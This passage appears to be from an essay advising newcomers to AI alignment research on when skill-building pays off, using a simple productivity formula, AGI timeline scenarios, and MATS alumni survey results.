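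Critch ranked agent foundations first for learning because its researchers do the most to question assumptions behind other approaches to safety. Researchers who train interacting systems see firsthand how hard it is to make them behave well. Those who work with robots have to deal with people who can't consciously model everything the robot might do, and Critch expects society to be in the same position with future AI.

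Low helpfulness can also mean that contributions do harm. Critch scored preference learning at 1 partly because companies would mostly use advances in it to release products faster. A newcomer can still learn from such an area by reading its papers and reproducing its results, without publishing improvements.

Critch calls the educational scores "entirely subjective", and they date from before chatbots changed the field. They also measure how well an area teaches someone to think about catastrophe, which may not help them find a job. Agent foundations has the highest score, but according to Shah, jobs helping with conceptual research were relatively uncommon outside the Alignment Research Center.

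### When a year of training pays

Suppose a researcher has *H* useful years left and would produce one unit of output in each. She can instead train for *s* years, produce nothing during that time, and multiply her yearly output by *m* afterwards. She then produces *m*(*H* − *s*) units instead of *H*, so training pays if

*m > H ÷ (H − s).*

But most training produces some output. If she produces a fraction *f* of her usual output while she trains, the condition becomes *m > (H − fs) ÷ (H − s)*. The table shows how much one year of training has to multiply her later output.

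| Useful years left | No output during training | Half the usual output during training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2 |

A researcher who spends a year training has to make up for the lost work afterward. If she has ten years left, including the training year, she needs to become only 11 percent more productive, which a year of good supervision could easily achieve. If she has 18 months left, she would have to triple her output. A beginner who can't yet do the work has to train anyway, so for her this calculation is mainly a reason to keep the training short.

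The course's condition about drifting intentions raises the threshold. If a year of training adds a 20 percent chance that she leaves for unrelated work, she has to divide the figures in the middle column by 0.8. With three years left, this raises the threshold from 1.5 to about 1.9.

She can use the same reasoning to compare two year-long projects. Suppose project A gives 1 unit of impact that year and raises her later output by 10 percent, while project B gives only 0.2 units but raises her later output by 50 percent. Project B is better if she has more than three useful years, including the year of the project. Many pairs of projects will differ less than this, because a researcher who works on an important problem under a good mentor can have an impact now and also raise her later output.

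A PhD is the largest version of this choice. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), by an adviser at the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses forecasts from the website Metaculus as an example. Forecasters gave a 41 percent chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later, and a 9 percent chance that it had already arrived by the question's definition. Excluding that 9 percent, someone who delayed her career by six years would still have a 45 percent chance of starting before AGI arrived, so the delay would be worthwhile if it a bit more than doubled her impact.

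This understates the harm of the delay. If AGI arrives after seven years, someone who waited six has only one year left to work, but the calculation includes no loss for that case. In favour of a PhD, the adviser points out that PhD students do research. Collin Burns, for example, published a paper in the second year of his PhD that the adviser cites as a real contribution. Some careers also require a PhD, and how well a person suits a particular programme may matter more than any of these figures. Nanda, who doesn't have a PhD, told Wiblin that students should treat one as a place to gain skills and leave if something better comes along.

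### How much time is left, and which skills last

*H* depends on more than the time until AGI. A researcher's useful years also end if AI systems do her work so well that she adds nothing, or if companies and governments have already made the decisions she hoped to influence. *H* can therefore differ from one skill to another.

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, its cofounder Benjamin Todd described three possible futures. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and may reach AGI by about 2030. In the middle one, they automate it in the early 2030s. In the slowest, progress stalls, perhaps for several decades. Todd thinks people may do more good in the fast future because fewer people will have prepared for it. But a student's ability to help grows quickly. Todd guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help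 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

Todd concludes that younger people should usually plan for a somewhat slower scenario than the fastest one, while established people, who have less to gain from more training, can focus on the fastest. The advice is sensible, although the figures of 10 and 100 describe an unusually successful career.

Uncertainty about *H* makes training slightly more attractive than it first seems. Suppose a newcomer is considering two years of training and thinks she is equally likely to have one useful year or ten. If she plans around the average of 5.5 years, training must multiply her yearly output by 1.6 to break even. But in the one-year case she can lose only one year to training, not two, so the correct threshold is 1.4. If a year's work would be worth three times as much in the one-year case, the threshold rises back to 1.6.

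She also has to consider how long a skill will stay valuable. With five years left, spending a year on training that raises her output by 50 percent lets her produce 6 units of work instead of 5. If AI takes over the skill two years after she learns it, she produces 3 units in those two years and 2 in the remaining two, for the same total of 5 she would have reached without training.

The people MATS interviewed expected organisations to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected research taste, strategic judgment, working with people and directing AI systems to matter more. They had already seen senior engineers get more out of AI tools, because the seniors could recognise badly designed code that juniors often accepted. When a reader asked how well similar forecasts from 2024 had held up, a MATS team member replied that nobody had formally checked,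 but the forecasts seemed right about the direction of change.

However, some parts of research taste may become obsolete sooner than others. On tasks with a measurable score, AI models already choose experiments more efficiently than human experts, so practice at that kind of choice may soon lose its value. Deciding what to measure, and whether the measurement is relevant to the danger, will probably stay valuable for longer. A newcomer who expects this should look for projects that require her to make those decisions and defend them to someone experienced.

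AI can also make training faster. Nanda thought better language models explained a good part of his MATS trainees' improvement over half a year. If a newcomer with 18 months left can learn in six months what used to take a year, the multiplier she needs falls from 3 to 1.5. But she may learn less if an agent does the part she was trying to practise.

John Wentworth reportedly thinks people must work through about five years of bad ideas before they produce possibly good ones. If that is right and AI can't speed up the process, someone with three useful years left won't become an original theorist in time, and would do better to join a promising existing project.

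### What happened to people who trained

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or the related field of AI control, and another 29 percent did alignment research independently. 68 percent had published alignment research during or after the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong.

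People who have left a field are probably less likely to answer a survey about it. The 78 percent would fall to 36 percent of all alumni if none of the nonrespondents were working on alignment, and rise to 90 percent if all of them were.

It is harder to know what these people would have done without the programme. Of the respondents, 78 percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, but "possibly" is a weak claim, and people are poor judges of how their careers would otherwise have gone. MATS is also very selective. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers. Many people selected this way would probably have done well anyway. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, as Azoulay and colleagues did with medical grants.

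The surveys are more informative about what trainees think they gained. Among alumni who got past a first job interview, 49 percent told MATS that the programme had improved their research or technical skills, and 38 percent that it had given them career capital employers could recognise. Overall, 63 percent had met a research collaborator. In a 2025 MATS survey of 123 alumni on how the programme had helped, better skills received 32 mentions, a stronger CV 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. The last three together had more than twice as many mentions as skills, although one person could have given several answers. *MATS (2026)* advises treating this survey's results as an upper bound, because successful alumni were more likely to take part.

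Some MATS alumni thought they had given something up by taking part. One thought they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine learning job with harder technical problems. Another, who would probably not have gone into technical research without the programme, was less than 70 percent sure that the change was good. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS found that a lack of mentorship and collaborators held trainees back less than before, but over 60 percent still considered their publication record an obstacle.

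Publications take time, so a newcomer can't count on a three-month project to give her a paper by the time she applies for her next job. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 203 of the 295 people in its records from programmes 5 to 8 (69 percent) had at least one later publication. Only 14 percent of the 87 people from programme 9 did, after about six months.

Average gains may also be a poor guide to total impact. After the summer 2023 programme, MATS staff thought it plausible that the top one to five trainees accounted for most of its impact. Alumni have founded several research organisations, and one former trainee told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. If a few such cases matter most, the programme could be very valuable even when the typical trainee gains little.

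A well-scored research plan is weak evidence that a beginner will carry it out well. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* offers a small test of this by comparing reviewers' scores for trainees' plans with mentors' ratings of the trainees' work. The correlations in three successive programmes were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06, and the plan scores had almost no correlation with later publications. Both sets of scores could still be accurate, because the reviewers may have judged how well a plan would reduce AI risk while the mentors judged how well the trainee did research.

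MATS similarly reports that scores on a coding test predicted who got into the programme but not how mentors later rated them. This may be partly because most people who got in had done well on the test, so their scores varied less. Still, practising for such a test could help a newcomer get a place without making her a better researcher.

### Three projects in three weeks

Garrett, Chu and Johannes, the trainees who gave up looking for a way to turn intuitive concepts into exact mathematical ones, had chosen that project by working backward. Garrett and colleagues describe writing "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard and drawing arrows down to the problems that make it hard, then to the problems behind those. Each trainee made a separate diagram, then they merged the diagrams and looked for problems that kept appearing. One was that nobody had exact definitions of important concepts such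 as agency.

They had avoided reading other people's research first so that they wouldn't copy it. Looking back, they thought they should have drawn one diagram before reading and another afterwards, adding the obstacles that researchers had run into. A beginner can backchain correctly and still get a poor answer if she doesn't know what the steps in the chain are.

The trainees' second project was to improve information theory with ideas from other mathematical work on reasoning under uncertainty. They dropped it when Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how it would solve alignment and they couldn't give one. For the third, they planned to compare a language model's weights before and after reinforcement learning to see which changes made it behave more like an agent. A reader doubted that they could separate those changes from the others. They expected to learn a great deal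 from the data anyway, and this was the first of the three projects that let them test their ideas directly on a model.

Some alignment researchers began by looking for the single most important problem in the field, but struggled to come up with ideas for solving it. They came to prefer listing several very important problems and waiting for a clever idea about any of them. This is a good compromise for newcomers, who can seldom tell which of several problems matters most but may be able to rule out the unimportant ones.

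Their experience also shows how easily a beginner can misread a mentor. They were excited when Wentworth called their first project the best he had heard yet, but they later explained that it was among the first he had looked at and that the others were even worse.

### How skill-building can go wrong

The first topic someone learns may become the only one she feels able to work on. Kyle Myers's study of grants showed that established scientists are reluctant to change topic, and a newcomer probably becomes reluctant too as she specialises. Early training can also teach her to dismiss good questions. One critic of deferring to senior researchers guessed that quantum computing came decades later than it could have because young physicists curious about the foundations of quantum mechanics heard that it was a bad topic and learned to prefer difficult calculations. Nobody can check this guess,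 but the danger is greater in a young field, where the experts may be wrong about what matters.

Popular topics can also fall out of favour quickly. Interpretability featured in 52 percent of the presentations that MATS counted in its winter 2023–24 programme. Within two years, leading researchers had lowered their hopes for the field's most popular method. Nanda warns that newcomers who catch up by reading often start on topics that experienced people are leaving. Starting on such a topic does less damage if the first projects take a few days each and use skills that other topics also need, such as designing a controlled comparison.

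Unimportant projects may also teach poor taste. A researcher develops taste by finding out which of her choices were good. If she chooses projects because they are easy to publish, she will mostly learn what is easy to publish. She can practise judgment separately by predicting the result of an experiment before she runs it, or by writing down what she expects a mentor to say about an idea. In a workshop, Garrett and colleagues' cohort tried to predict Wentworth's feedback on other people's proposals. Since experienced safety researchers often disagree about proposals, she should compare her predictions with more than one person's views, or she may only learn to imitate her mentor.

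The most serious objection is that someone can always justify another year of preparation. Under the formula above, one more year is worthwhile as long as she has more than *m* ÷ (*m* − 1) useful years left. If each year of training makes her 20 percent more productive, that threshold is six years, so someone with ten years left should train for four and then start. But if she still thinks she has ten years left every time she checks, she will train forever if she follows the formula. In practice, training usually helps less each year, which is a reason to stop sooner. If the second year would add only 10 percent, she would need more than 11 years left to justify it, so she should stop after the first.

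Most people who do a fellowship don't seem to do another. In one count of 647 participants in nine late-stage programmes, 11 percent did another fellowship afterwards, and for MATS the figure was 7 percent. The count leaves out people who put off direct work in other ways, such as by taking another degree.

A newcomer can avoid using skill-building as an indefinite excuse for low-impact projects by naming the later work that requires the skill and setting a deadline in advance. She might allow herself 12 months, or until she finishes her first paper if that comes sooner. After that, she would take on a project only if it had a believable route to impact of its own, however much it might teach her. She should give the deadline to a mentor or friend who will ask about it, and move it only if her estimate of the time left has changed for a reason she can explain to them.
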